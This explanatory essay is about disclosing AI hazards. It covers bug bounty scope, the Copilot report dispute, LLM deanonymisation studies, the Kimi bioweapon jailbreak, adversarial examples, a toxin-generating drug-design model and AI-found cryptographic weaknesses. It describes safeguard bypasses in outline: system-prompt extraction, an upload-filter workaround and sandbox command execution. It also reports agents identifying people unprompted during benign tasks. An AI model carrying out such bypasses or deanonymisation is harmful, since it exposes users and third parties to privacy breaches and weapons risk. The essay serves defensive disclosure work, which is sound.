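The exclusions cover many of the problems that are reported publicly. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported incidents that the team linked to companies in its sample, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overrepresents harms that journalists can easily see.

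### What the main programmes pay for

Most of these rules belong to bug bounty programmes, so they determine what a company will pay for, but the company may still want to read reports that earn nothing. Google has since announced a dedicated reward programme for AI. SecurityWeek reports that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems (cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer wants). Google still encourages people to report them, but does not think a reward programme is the right way to deal with problems of content.

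One exclusion in a March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* directly concerns capabilities. It covers the harmful use of an AI product for something that other tools already make possible. Its two examples are answering a harmful question when the answer is already online and finding a vulnerability in open-source software, which public analysis tools can also do. Google (2023) used both examples in its original criteria for AI reports.

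The principle is sensible because it is about uplift. But the second example is outdated. By early 2026, Anthropic's model was finding serious flaws in Firefox, an open-source browser, that evidently remained despite years of access to public tools. Read literally, the rule would put a report about that ability out of scope because other tools can also find some flaws.

When Piao and colleagues studied OpenAI, it offered only a separate, unpaid channel for reporting AI problems. It now has a Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. For reports of hijacking an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a user's behalf), the attack has to work at least half the time. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500 for severe, consistently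 reproducible problems that come with recommended remedies.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they have a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition, like Transluce's requirement of a specific fix, would exclude most capabilities.

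OpenAI also runs a private programme for universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge. In 2026 it doubled the reward to $50,000. Since 27 July, only GPT-5.6 has been in scope. The programme rewards people for getting past a safeguard, not for discovering a new capability behind it.

Anthropic's invitation is the most open of those that Piao and colleagues quote. The company seeks "any reports on model safety concerns" about its Claude models and has extended its bounty programme to safeguards. Microsoft's more conventional *Copilot Bounty Program* offers between $100 and $30,000 for security vulnerabilities in its AI assistant that could affect customers. The meaning of "security vulnerability" was publicly disputed.

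### The Copilot dispute

The cybersecurity engineer John Russell said he had found four security problems in Copilot. According to the security blogs TecnetOne and HackingPassion, he got the assistant to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions Microsoft gives it. He also bypassed the limits on file types by uploading a file encoded as text, and ran commands in the sandbox, the isolated environment where Copilot executes code. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

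The technology news site BleepingComputer covered the disagreement on 6 January 2026, in *Are Copilot prompt injection flaws vulnerabilities or AI limits?* According to Mynavi News's Japanese summary, Microsoft replied that it had assessed Russell's reports against its published criteria. Microsoft said a report can fall out of scope if nobody has crossed a security boundary, if the effect stays within the requester's environment, or if the exposed information is too low in privilege to count.

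A security boundary keeps people and programs from reaching what they aren't allowed to, such as another customer's files. By that definition, a user who runs commands inside his own sandbox has not crossed a security boundary.

Not all other researchers sided with Russell. One agreed that the upload bypass was a vulnerability. Others thought Copilot was simply failing to check its input properly. They still called this a vulnerability, but didn't think it appropriate to demand a fix for each small instance. BleepingComputer concluded that the researchers and Microsoft defined "vulnerability" differently. The researchers thought a risk was enough, while Microsoft wanted to see somebody clearly cross a boundary.

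Microsoft's test has the advantage that both sides can check it, and the company does act on reports that pass. In 2025 the security firm Aim found a way to extract data through Copilot, which it named EchoLeak. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing. Aim's co-founder Gruss blamed design flaws in AI agents generally and hoped that other vendors would "wake up".

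In 2026 the security company Varonis reported another way to steal data through Copilot. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* describes three weaknesses that are not very worrying alone but together make the theft possible. Microsoft rated the combination critical and patched it. If three people had reported the weaknesses separately, some of those reports might well have failed the boundary test. This supports the researchers who object to the test, since a vendor that closes minor reports one at a time may not notice that the weaknesses can be combined into a serious attack.

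A dangerous capability never qualifies under bug bounty rules that require an attacker to cross the vendor's security boundary, because the attacker crosses a boundary that belongs to the victim, who has no say in those rules.

### A capability that four developers heard about

Staab, Vero and colleagues reported a capability to the developers as early as 2023. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested whether language models could work out personal facts from ordinary online posts. For example, when a writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

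The team at ETH Zurich collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. It then gave the posts to nine models. GPT-4, the best of them, was right 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three guesses. People doing the same work cost about 100 times as much and took about 240 times as long. After commercial anonymisation software had removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%.

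The models were reading the posts closely, as their developers intended, rather than leaking stored data. Developers could have trained their models to refuse such requests, but few had tried. Meta's models refused none of them, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Even Google's figure may overstate its protection against these requests, because many of the refusals came when posts mentioned subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different filter.

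Before publishing, the team contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google and gave them access to all its data. The team describes the result as "an active discussion" and doesn't report a fix. It is hard to see what would have ended an ordinary embargo. The team released its code, prompts and 525 synthetic examples, but kept the real Reddit profiles private. It reasoned that people could already do this kind of profiling and that the public needed to know.

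### From guessing attributes to naming people

By early 2026 language models could sometimes name the person as well. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used interviews that Anthropic had published the previous month, including 125 with scientists. With widely available models and web search, Li linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, which in some cases identified the interviewee. The models' safeguards did not prevent this, because Li could split the job into harmless-looking tasks.

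Li notified Anthropic and described the method only in outline. Anthropic develops models, but its role as publisher of the interviews mattered more here. No developer can easily make models worse at recognising a research project, whereas the publisher of a dataset can redact it or take it down. Neither step would affect copies that people had already downloaded.

A month later, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reported larger tests. The team took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had openly linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details, and asked an AI agent to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On Li's interviews, the agent appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists, though the team had to check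 those matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

In a separate test, the team matched Hacker News accounts against a pool of LinkedIn profiles. When 99% of its guesses had to be right, the system found 45.1% of the true matches. An older technique that did not use language models found 0.1%. These figures probably overstate the danger to people who are trying to hide, since people who publicly link two accounts may also be careless about other details. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think the rate of wrong guesses, at least, should carry over to real cases.

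They suggest that AI companies watch for misuse and train models to refuse, but they don't expect this to work well. Their method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which customers routinely ask models to do for innocent reasons. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that AI agents sometimes identified people during benign tasks without being asked. A filter that looks for suspicious requests would miss those cases.

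Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent, exact prompts, code and processed data, arguing that releasing the code would make it trivial to attack real accounts. Ko and colleagues published their code, which includes a controlled benchmark for measuring the risk. The teams may have chosen differently partly because a benchmark helps people who build defences more than a working attack on live profiles does. Staab and colleagues had released code in 2023, but their models guessed attributes and did not produce names.

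Lermen and colleagues justify publishing by saying that the capability is already widely available and that any moderately sophisticated actor could do what they did. Google uses much the same argument to exclude reports from its bounty programme. The argument can support both decisions, because if a danger already exists elsewhere, Google has less reason to pay for news of it and researchers have less reason to keep it from the public.

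### What a finder can do after a refusal

It usually makes sense to narrow the report first, because this takes the least effort and keeps the conversation private. The finder looks for a part of the finding that the company's stated reason doesn't cover. If the company says it can't reproduce the result, the finder can send the number of attempts and successes. If it says the problem affects only the user's own session, the finder can use two test accounts to check whether one user can reach the other's data. If it says no patch is possible, the finder can propose a limit, such as a cap on how many people one customer may look up in a day.

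If the finder narrows the report to a small part of the problem, the company may fix that part and close the case even though the capability is still there. The finder should say in the report that the fix would be partial, and should avoid exaggerating a minor bug to get the company to consider the larger problem.

Researchers could also notify the deployer. Many AI products run on another company's model, and an outsider may not know which one. Piao and colleagues recommend that the makers of such products either pass relevant reports on to the model's developer or say which AI services they depend on. A deployer can't retrain the model, but it can disable a feature or restrict who uses it. Online forums may be able to do more about de-anonymisation than any AI company. Lermen and colleagues suggest that forums limit how fast outsiders can collect posts, detect automated scraping and restrict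 bulk exports.

A finder can also go to a regulator, which does not need the company to agree there is a bug. Staab and colleagues point out that the attributes they inferred count as personal data under EU law. A data protection authority might therefore take up a finding that every bounty programme excludes, although its powers vary by country and kind of harm.

The last option is to publish, as Project Zero does when a software vendor dismisses a report. This would suit Copilot's upload filter but is less suitable for a dangerous capability, because the vendor's opinion of its own product is no evidence of what a criminal would learn from the details. As a compromise, Lermen and colleagues published the success rates, costs and limitations so that users could judge the danger, but withheld what an attacker would need to repeat the work quickly.

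Before going public, a finder should read the company's legal terms. Among the policies that mention AI, 67% offer researchers some protection from legal action, compared with 18% of those that don't. That protection may not cover testing the company has declared out of scope.

### Telling a reasoned refusal from an evasive one

A finder should take a refusal seriously if the company has understood the finding, applied a rule it had already published, and been honest about the remaining danger. Google's position on jailbreaks mostly meets this standard, since it gives its reasons, concedes that a complete fix may be infeasible, and still asks for reports. OpenAI also admits that it can't fix model problems directly, though that leaves open what it will do about any particular one.

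An evasive company might dispute a claim the finder never made, or raise a new objection each time the finder answers the last one. It might call a behaviour expected when it promised the opposite in its own system card. The clearest warning sign is when a company says there is nothing to fix but still asks the finder to keep quiet. It is then asking for an embargo without offering the repair that normally justifies one. The company may fear misuse, but then it has admitted that the finding is dangerous and should explain what it is doing about it.

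Microsoft's reply about Copilot falls somewhere in between. Its criteria were public and its reasons plausible, but the statement BleepingComputer obtained listed possible grounds for exclusion without saying which applied to each of Russell's reports. A finder who gets a reply like this can ask which grounds apply to each report and what evidence would change the decision. A company that has thought about the reports should be able to answer in a few lines.

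The claim that something is "already possible with other tools" needs checking separately, because it can be true even when a new tool makes the harm more likely. A skilled investigator could have identified many of the Hacker News users from the same clues, given a few hours for each. Nobody would have spent that long on most of them, but somebody might if it took only $4 a person.

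## When nobody can fix the hazard

Microsoft could have changed Copilot after Russell's reports but saw no need to. Other findings reach people who would gladly help but have nothing they can change, and for some there is no obvious recipient at all. An owner can be missing in at least four ways:

- The developer is easy to find, but copies of its model are on other people's computers.
- The weakness is in a method that many products use and nobody maintains.
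- The hazard comes from an ordinary research tool that someone has pointed at a harmful goal.
- A standards body looks after the weak component and can publish a replacement, but can't install it for anybody.

### Copies that the developer cannot recall

In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that it could bypass the safeguards on Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, BBC). The researchers got both models to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that after the jailbreak a model would discuss any topic and suggest harmful ideas unprompted, which suggests a universal safeguard failure.

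Mindgard notified Moonshot on 27 July, according to the Hebrew report *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת* (Wolman, 2026). The BBC published its story 64 days later, on 29 September, which gave Moonshot slightly longer than the 60 days Transluce usually allows. Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard. It also said it welcomed third-party input, but Wolman reports that it criticised Mindgard's decision to publish, which Garraghan defended.

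Moonshot released K3's weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 27 July, the day of the notice, according to the trade publication Forkast. Insurance Journal (2026) confirms that developers can download the model, change it and host it themselves. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* describes Kimi in general as open-weight, which would include K2.6. K3 Swarm's status is less clear. Its name suggests a product that Moonshot built on K3, so someone who has K3's weights may not have the whole product. Moonshot may therefore control every copy of Swarm but not the downloaded copies of its underlying model.

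Moonshot's filters and account controls run on its own servers, so improving them doesn't affect copies of the model that people have downloaded and run themselves. Retraining produces a new set of weights, but the old ones stay on every computer that already has them.

Firefox users install patches because the patches protect them. Someone who wants Kimi's help with an attack has no such reason to install safer weights, because the only change they would notice is that the model no longer helps. Users can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so Mindgard's jailbreak matters mostly as an easier option for people who lack the skill or computing power to do that.

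K3's size gives some protection for now. Forkast puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes, far too large to run on an ordinary computer, so many people will rent access to the model from a hosting company. Those companies can add filters and close accounts, and Hugging Face could stop offering the file. None of this would stop a group that already has the weights and can afford the hardware.

Moonshot may have been able to fix part of what Mindgard reported. According to Mint, Mindgard said that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on computing resources connected to the model and reach the internet from there. If those resources belong to Moonshot, the company can restrict what the model does with them without changing the weights. The 64 days were useful for that kind of repair. They were much less useful for dealing with the downloaded copies, although Moonshot could have used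 the time to warn the companies that host its models.

The danger of the remaining exposure depends on uplift, which nobody appears to have measured. Mint notes that the researchers did not establish whether the models' answers about weapons or assassinations would work. Forkast describes a separate assessment of K3 in which the model helped with offensive hacking "without pushback". If the model doesn't refuse, an attacker needs no jailbreak, and the worrying finding is the capability.

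Experts told the BBC that attention should also go to finding and prosecuting people who misuse these systems. That is sensible when nobody can recall the copies, but it works better against someone who leaves records with a hosting company than against someone running K3 in their own building.

### A method that nobody maintains

Mindgard had a company to notify, but the problem in CERT/CC's vulnerability note VU#425163, published on 19 March 2020, has no vendor. CERT/CC normally uses these notes to describe a flaw and its remedy to the public. This one concerns classifiers trained by gradient descent. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian".

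Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. The network is a function $f$ with a large set of adjustable numbers, $\theta$. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a label. A loss function $L$ measures how far that label is from the correct one, $y$. Ideally, training would find the numbers that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\theta_{\star} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, L(f(\theta, x),\, y)$$

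Finding the exact minimum is usually impractical, so gradient descent adjusts the numbers a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces the loss, until it reaches a good enough approximation, $\hat{\theta}$. The flaw is that an attacker can take an input $x$ that the trained network labels correctly and find another input, $x'$, that differs from $x$ by less than some small amount $\epsilon$ but receives a completely different label, often one the attacker chooses.

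CERT/CC gave examples from speech recognition, facial recognition and driving. In March 2019, researchers made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes on a closed course by putting stickers on the road. In the cases CERT/CC knew about, attackers needed anywhere from seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary machines.

In the space for vendor information, CERT/CC wrote that "no vendors have been notified or listed here", because the note did not describe any particular product. It said it knew of no specific practical solution, but recommended two general defences. Developers could train their models on manipulated examples, which makes attacks harder without ruling them out. Deployers could add other protections around the model, as with any software that strangers can reach. CERT/CC warned against two other proposed defences, which fail if the attacker knows about them.

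So the note reached everyone at once, and what readers could do depended on where they used a classifier. A company sorting its own archive could probably ignore it, but one using a classifier to detect malicious software had more reason to worry, because attackers choose the classifier's inputs. The note gave that company a reason to add a second check or to stop relying on the classifier alone. Every network trained this way was still open to manipulation, including those whose owners had followed the advice.

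Publishing also carried little risk, because an attacker would have learned almost nothing new from CERT/CC's note. Researchers had been writing about these attacks since 2004 and, by one count, had published more than 1,900 papers on them between 2014 and 2020. A newly discovered method for causing harm would give attackers new information, so the note is a poor precedent for publishing one.

#### Whether a method can have a vulnerability number

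In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws like this received CVE identifiers, which security teams use to track vulnerabilities. Three of these four researchers had helped write the note. They were interested in CVE identifiers because organisations act on them. Scanning software looks for them, and US rules tell civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, which people usually take to mean those with a CVE identifier.

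The rules for assigning CVE numbers start with the product's owner. Anything the owner considers a vulnerability counts as one. For a published algorithm, the owner is often a standards body. For example, the Internet Engineering Task Force published the specification of MD5, an algorithm for producing short fingerprints of files, and MD5's weakness has a CVE number. Nobody maintains gradient descent in that way. Spring and colleagues considered treating the researchers who first described the basic training method in the late 1980s as its vendor, but thought them poorly suited to maintaining it.

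The rules allow other grounds for assigning a number, including harm to users and the judgement of the organisation assigning it. They also distinguish methods that people can use safely from methods that they can't. For example, computers make predictable errors with fractions, but programmers know how to allow for them, so a program that fails to do so gets its own number. No secure way to train a model by gradient descent was known, which suggested that the whole method should get a single number.

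Spring and colleagues concluded that, under a strict reading of the rules, the flaw qualified for a vulnerability number. Several analysts at CERT/CC disagreed and preferred to list it as a general type of weakness, partly because the method had no owner and partly because many organisations must fix numbered vulnerabilities promptly. A number would have obliged those organisations to fix something that nobody knew how to fix. The paper did not resolve the disagreement.

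Spring and colleagues had similar trouble with severity. Security teams commonly use CVSS, a system that scores severity from 0 to 10 based on a reasonable worst case. For a method that steers cars, a reasonable worst case is a crash, so they arrived at 10, which they thought was probably wrong. The published note shows a base score of 0 because its authors left every field blank, so sorting CERT/CC's notes by score would have put it at the bottom.

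Notifying the affected companies was no easier, because there was no list of which products used which algorithms, and companies rarely disclose what is inside their products. Researchers in the field also tended to publish immediately, without warning developers, so a coordinator's request for an embargo would have been unfamiliar to them.

#### Making the problem small enough for somebody to own

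Spring and colleagues then tried assigning the number to a particular trained model instead of the method. Their example was a T-shirt whose pattern stopped two widely used image-recognition systems from detecting its wearer. Nobody could repair the method, but people using those systems could get quite specific advice. A site that needed to detect intruders might switch to infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools a heat sensor is much harder to make. It could also require everyone on site to wear a uniform.

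Those measures change the model's surroundings but not the model. Householder, one of the paper's authors, has similarly pointed out that buildings were not vulnerable to aeroplanes until aeroplanes were invented. A sticker on a stop sign likewise posed no machine-learning hazard until cars began to drive themselves. If a change in the surroundings can create a vulnerability, another change can sometimes reduce it, and whoever controls a building or a road may be able to make that change without help from AI developers.

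Sometimes a model's owner can fix it too. Apple once dealt with a numbered vulnerability in Face ID, which unlocks its phones, by improving Face ID's machine learning models. It didn't publish details, so outsiders can't tell how completely the fix worked.

This suggests that someone with a finding about a general method should also look for the products where it does the most damage and report those separately, though there may be very many to report. Spring and colleagues expected several hundred new numbers a year if models received them, and feared that researchers might stop sharing models if a number seemed to discredit their work. Their analysis was a thought experiment and contains no evidence about whether the original note led anyone to change a system.

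### A drug-design program that proposed poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. The Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the company to speak at a conference about how such software might be misused. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) describes the conference series as a meeting place for scientists and specialists in arms control and international security. The company's staff had never considered the question, and decided to run an experiment to answer it.

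Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the result in a 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them. It normally rewards molecules likely to affect a disease and penalises those likely to be poisonous. For the experiment, the team made it reward predicted toxicity as well and steered it towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than any publicly known chemical weapon.

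The evidence stops at those predictions, because the team did not make or test any of the new molecules, or check whether anyone could make them. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Urbina and Ekins were uncomfortable with the results and decided not to narrow them further. The program generated VX even though the team had not given it VX's exact structure, which is some reason to take the other results seriously. But a program that finds a few real poisons may also propose thousands of molecules that are harmless, unstable or impossible to make.

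Outside experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that things that look possible in theory have repeatedly proved impossible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that software that could produce so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapon development. Hunter (2024) reports in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that another specialist, Kosal, sees a large gap between a predicted molecule and a usable weapon.

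*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, identifies the hazard as how easily the team redirected the software, and treats the toxicity of the particular molecules as a separate question. This is a fair reading of what the experiment showed, but it leaves open how much the software would help an attacker, since anyone who wants a nerve agent can already read about VX, and making it is the hard part. A new molecule would help mainly if it were easier to make than the known ones or absent from the lists governments use to control chemicals, and the experiment didn't examine either possibility.

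#### Who heard about it, and what they could do

Ekins, in the slides for his talk *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, says that the Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the commentary before the authors submitted it. The authors had already left out details of the method but made them available to the journal's reviewers. The editor and reviewers then cut more. Publication took five months, and Ekins says the journal released the commentary by accident, before telling the authors.

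Spiez's approval was useful but not fully independent, because Invernizzi worked there, though he contributed to the commentary in a personal capacity. A small company without security specialists still did well to find a government laboratory willing to read a draft. Few people who discover AI hazards will have an invitation from such a laboratory before they make the discovery.

Most official interest came after the experiment was public or about to be. In March 2022 the team briefed the White House's science office. In June, Ekins spoke to the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. He also lists a phone call from the FBI and invitations from a US defence agency and a workshop connected to the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention.

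These people could watch for suspicious chemical purchases or consider whether their lists of controlled substances were broad enough, but they could do very little about the software. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals owned MegaSyn and could decide who used it, but the program was built on open-source software, and similar programs were readily available. Nobody could solve the problem by removing the software's ability to recognise poisons, because drug designers need that ability to avoid toxic compounds. Better predictions of toxicity make medicines safer but also make this misuse more effective.

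The authors proposed that companies check the credentials of people who want to use such tools, or offer the tools only through an online service that limits each user's requests. Ekins told Scientific American that a service could be set up to generate only molecules with low predicted toxicity. These limits would work on new tools whose makers adopted them, but would not affect the open-source programs people already had. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation could be premature until somebody showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop. Software that designs proteins presents the same difficulty, except that many of its users must order DNA from a company that can check the order.

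The case also differs from a software flaw because the company created the list of 40,000 molecules by running its program, whereas the errors in Firefox existed whether or not anyone looked for them. Once the list existed, the company was responsible for keeping it from other people. It could protect or delete the list, but it could not control the idea once the commentary was out. Ekins later wrote that publishing had led to more engagement with the subject, but asked whether it should have happened at all. He recommended that researchers have a plan for what they will share and weigh the benefits and risks before they start, which is no longer possible for a finder who is already deciding whom to tell.

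### A public standard with a secret weakness

Cryptographic standards come closest to having a vendor. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. The agencies wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*, that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. In consultation with the companies, they assessed that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

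Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organisations to move as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of algorithms designed to resist attacks by both quantum and conventional computers.

Neither statement explained what the companies had discovered. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" important and could not yet give all the details. When somebody asked what was affected, he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography was. These are the two main methods for agreeing on secret keys and signing data. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and elliptic curve cryptography relies on a different mathematical problem. Prince was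 advising people on what to replace, and he did not say that anyone had broken either method.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced that unreleased versions of its model Claude had found a new theoretical method for cracking mathematical problems used in encryption, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Anthropic said that nobody could currently use the method for a practical attack. It is unclear whether this was one of the discoveries the agencies had in mind.

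The order of disclosure is easier to establish than its content. The AI companies told the government, and at least one internet infrastructure company received a briefing before the public statements. Everyone else learned that something had happened and what to do about it, but not which algorithms were weaker than expected or by how much.

The agencies asked the whole economy to change algorithms, which suggests a weakness in the mathematics behind widely used standards. Every correct implementation would share that weakness. If the problem were in a single piece of software, its maker could patch it, and the agencies would have had no obvious reason to give such broad advice. This is an inference, and if the details turned out to concern one company's product, the finding would belong in the ordinary disclosure process, with a named vendor and a date for the fix.

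#### How a standard gets replaced

Spring and colleagues distinguish several levels at which a weakness can enter a system: a program's configuration, the program itself, the communication protocol it follows, and the underlying algorithm. A flaw in an algorithm affects every protocol that uses it and every program that follows those protocols. They cite the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in which researchers found weaknesses in the early 1990s. Such cases have since become rare. Spring and colleagues thought the last one in conventional computing was probably MD5, against which practical attacks appeared in 2008.

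The owner of a standard can publish a better one and tell people to stop using the old one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this for post-quantum cryptography. The Boston Globe's *The race to save our secrets from the computers of the future* (2023) dates the start of the effort to 2016. In late 2022, President Biden signed a law requiring federal agencies to start checking which of their systems used encryption that would need replacing. NIST finished its standards in 2024, including one algorithm for agreeing on keys and another for digital signatures.

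After a standard is published, programmers still have to build the new algorithm into their products, and organisations have to find every place where they use the old one. Two computers can communicate securely only if both support the same method, so each may have to keep the old one for a while in case the other has not changed. *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency advises organisations to complete an early migration by January 2031, almost 15 years after NIST began. CERT/CC's disclosure policy allows more than its usual 45 days when the remedy means changing a standard, but no embargo could sensibly last 15 years.

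The agency's chief technology officer said about 70% of internet traffic in Britain already had post-quantum protection, The Korea Times reports. Traffic is probably easier to protect than passports, payment cards and industrial equipment, which also depend on cryptography and which people keep for years. A few companies make most browsers and run much of the web, and they can update their systems centrally.

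Even a complete migration would protect only messages sent with the new algorithm. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later, and someone who recorded a message in 2020 still has the copy encrypted with the old algorithm. The standards body cannot reach those recordings, just as Moonshot cannot reach the downloaded copies of K3.

#### Warning people without telling them what is wrong

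Luck allowed the agencies to give useful instructions in the December warning while keeping the discoveries secret. Governments had spent a decade preparing replacement algorithms because they feared quantum computers, and these were ready when AI companies found a different problem with the old ones. An organisation can switch to the new algorithms without knowing what that problem is. CERT/CC, by contrast, had been able to explain everything about gradient descent but recommend only partial defences.

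Secrecy made it hard to judge how urgent the move was. In a separate notice, the NSA described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. This is compatible with the joint statement, although The Korea Times treats the two as conflicting. The NSA was writing about AI and quantum computing together, and a serious threat over the coming years need not be immediate. Many readers would have struggled to tell that from the announcements. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell to its lowest price in two years, while shares in two large security companies rose by more than 13%. Experts told Arab News that the announcements did not mean anyone had broken current encryption.

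A security team with limited money also needed to know what to replace first. If the discovery made RSA much weaker and left elliptic curves almost untouched, the team should start with RSA. Prince's advice to assume both are vulnerable is cautious, but it gives no order for the work. The agencies may have judged that naming the weaker algorithm would point attackers towards the discovery. This is plausible because mathematicians often find a result faster once they know it exists and roughly where to look. Outsiders cannot check that judgement until more details appear.

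The replacements might also be weaker than people hope. Post-quantum algorithms rely on different mathematical problems, and nobody has proved that those are hard either. Cryptographers trust the algorithms because many capable people have tried and failed to solve the underlying problems, which is also why they trusted RSA. If AI systems are becoming good at finding mathematical shortcuts, they may find one for these problems too, and NIST would then need another replacement without having spent the past ten years preparing it.

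## Choosing whom to tell: those who can reduce the harm

The AI companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses had no vendor to notify, so they told the US government. Cloudflare, which can change how a large share of the web encrypts its traffic, was also briefed. Both could get people to replace the algorithms, although neither had made them.

When a hazard has no vendor to notify, the finder has to look for defenders instead, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm, whether or not they helped create it. For a dangerous capability, the model's developer is usually one of them, because it can restrict access, guard the weights against theft or delay a release.

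CERT/CC's 2017 guide describes disclosure as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". The finder of a browser flaw reaches that answer fairly soon, but someone who has found a dangerous capability could keep asking for weeks, because dozens of agencies and companies might help a little. Each of them might also leak the finding, so the finder needs some grounds for leaving people out.

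### Four tests for a recipient

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, looked for four qualities in a government body that receives safety reports: information security, technical competence, governance capacity and independence. With small changes, these can serve as tests for any recipient:

1. The recipient can do something that makes the harm less likely or less severe.
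2. It has the authority to do so.
3. It can keep the information safe.
4. It will not mainly exploit what it learns.

Before sending anything, the finder should be able to name what the recipient could do to reduce the harm. For example, a company that synthesizes DNA to order can change how it screens orders, while a think tank can write about the problem, which may be valuable later but doesn't reduce the harm now.

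People who understand a finding may lack the authority to act on it. A hospital's security engineer may know which system to disconnect but not have permission to do it, and an agency's AI experts may have no power to make anyone else act. These people can still check a finding or suggest whom to approach, but they may not need all the details.

To keep a report safe, a recipient needs a secure way to receive it, a short list of readers and, for a public body, some protection from public records laws.

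The last test contains the word "mainly" because nearly any competent defender could misuse a report. A rival developer can use a report to check its own model, but it may also learn that a valuable capability is within reach. Intelligence agencies pose a similar problem on a larger scale.

The table gives some starting points. A finder would still need to apply the tests to the particular office or company.

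| Hazard | Who can reduce the harm | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Software makers and open-source maintainers | Search their own code and patch it |
| | Operators of power, water and health systems | Install updates faster and limit how far an intruder can get |
| Designing dangerous biological agents | DNA synthesis companies | Improve their checks on orders and customers |
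| | Health agencies and vaccine developers | Prepare tests, treatments and vaccines |
| Designing toxic chemicals | Chemical suppliers and export-control authorities | Question unusual orders and update lists of controlled substances |
| Weakening widely used cryptography | Standards bodies, browser makers and internet infrastructure companies | Publish replacements and switch traffic to them |
| Identifying anonymous people | Online forums and publishers of data | Limit bulk collection and redact identifying details |
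| A model acting outside human control | The developer and companies that rent out computing power | Contain the model, shut it down or refuse to run it |

These defenders work at different speeds. A company that rents out computing power can close an account the same day, while a standards body may need years. It usually makes sense to tell the developer early, because restricting the model gives everyone else more time, and then to tell the defenders whose work takes longest.

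### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

A researcher who discovers a biological hazard may not know anyone at a DNA synthesis company, let alone the right person in government. In June 2024 a group of policy researchers proposed a system for getting such findings to the right people, loosely modelled on CVD and called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities (CDDC). They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and universities, and revised the design in response to their criticism. The interviews are good evidence of what stops people from reporting, but they can't show that the system would work, since nobody had built it.

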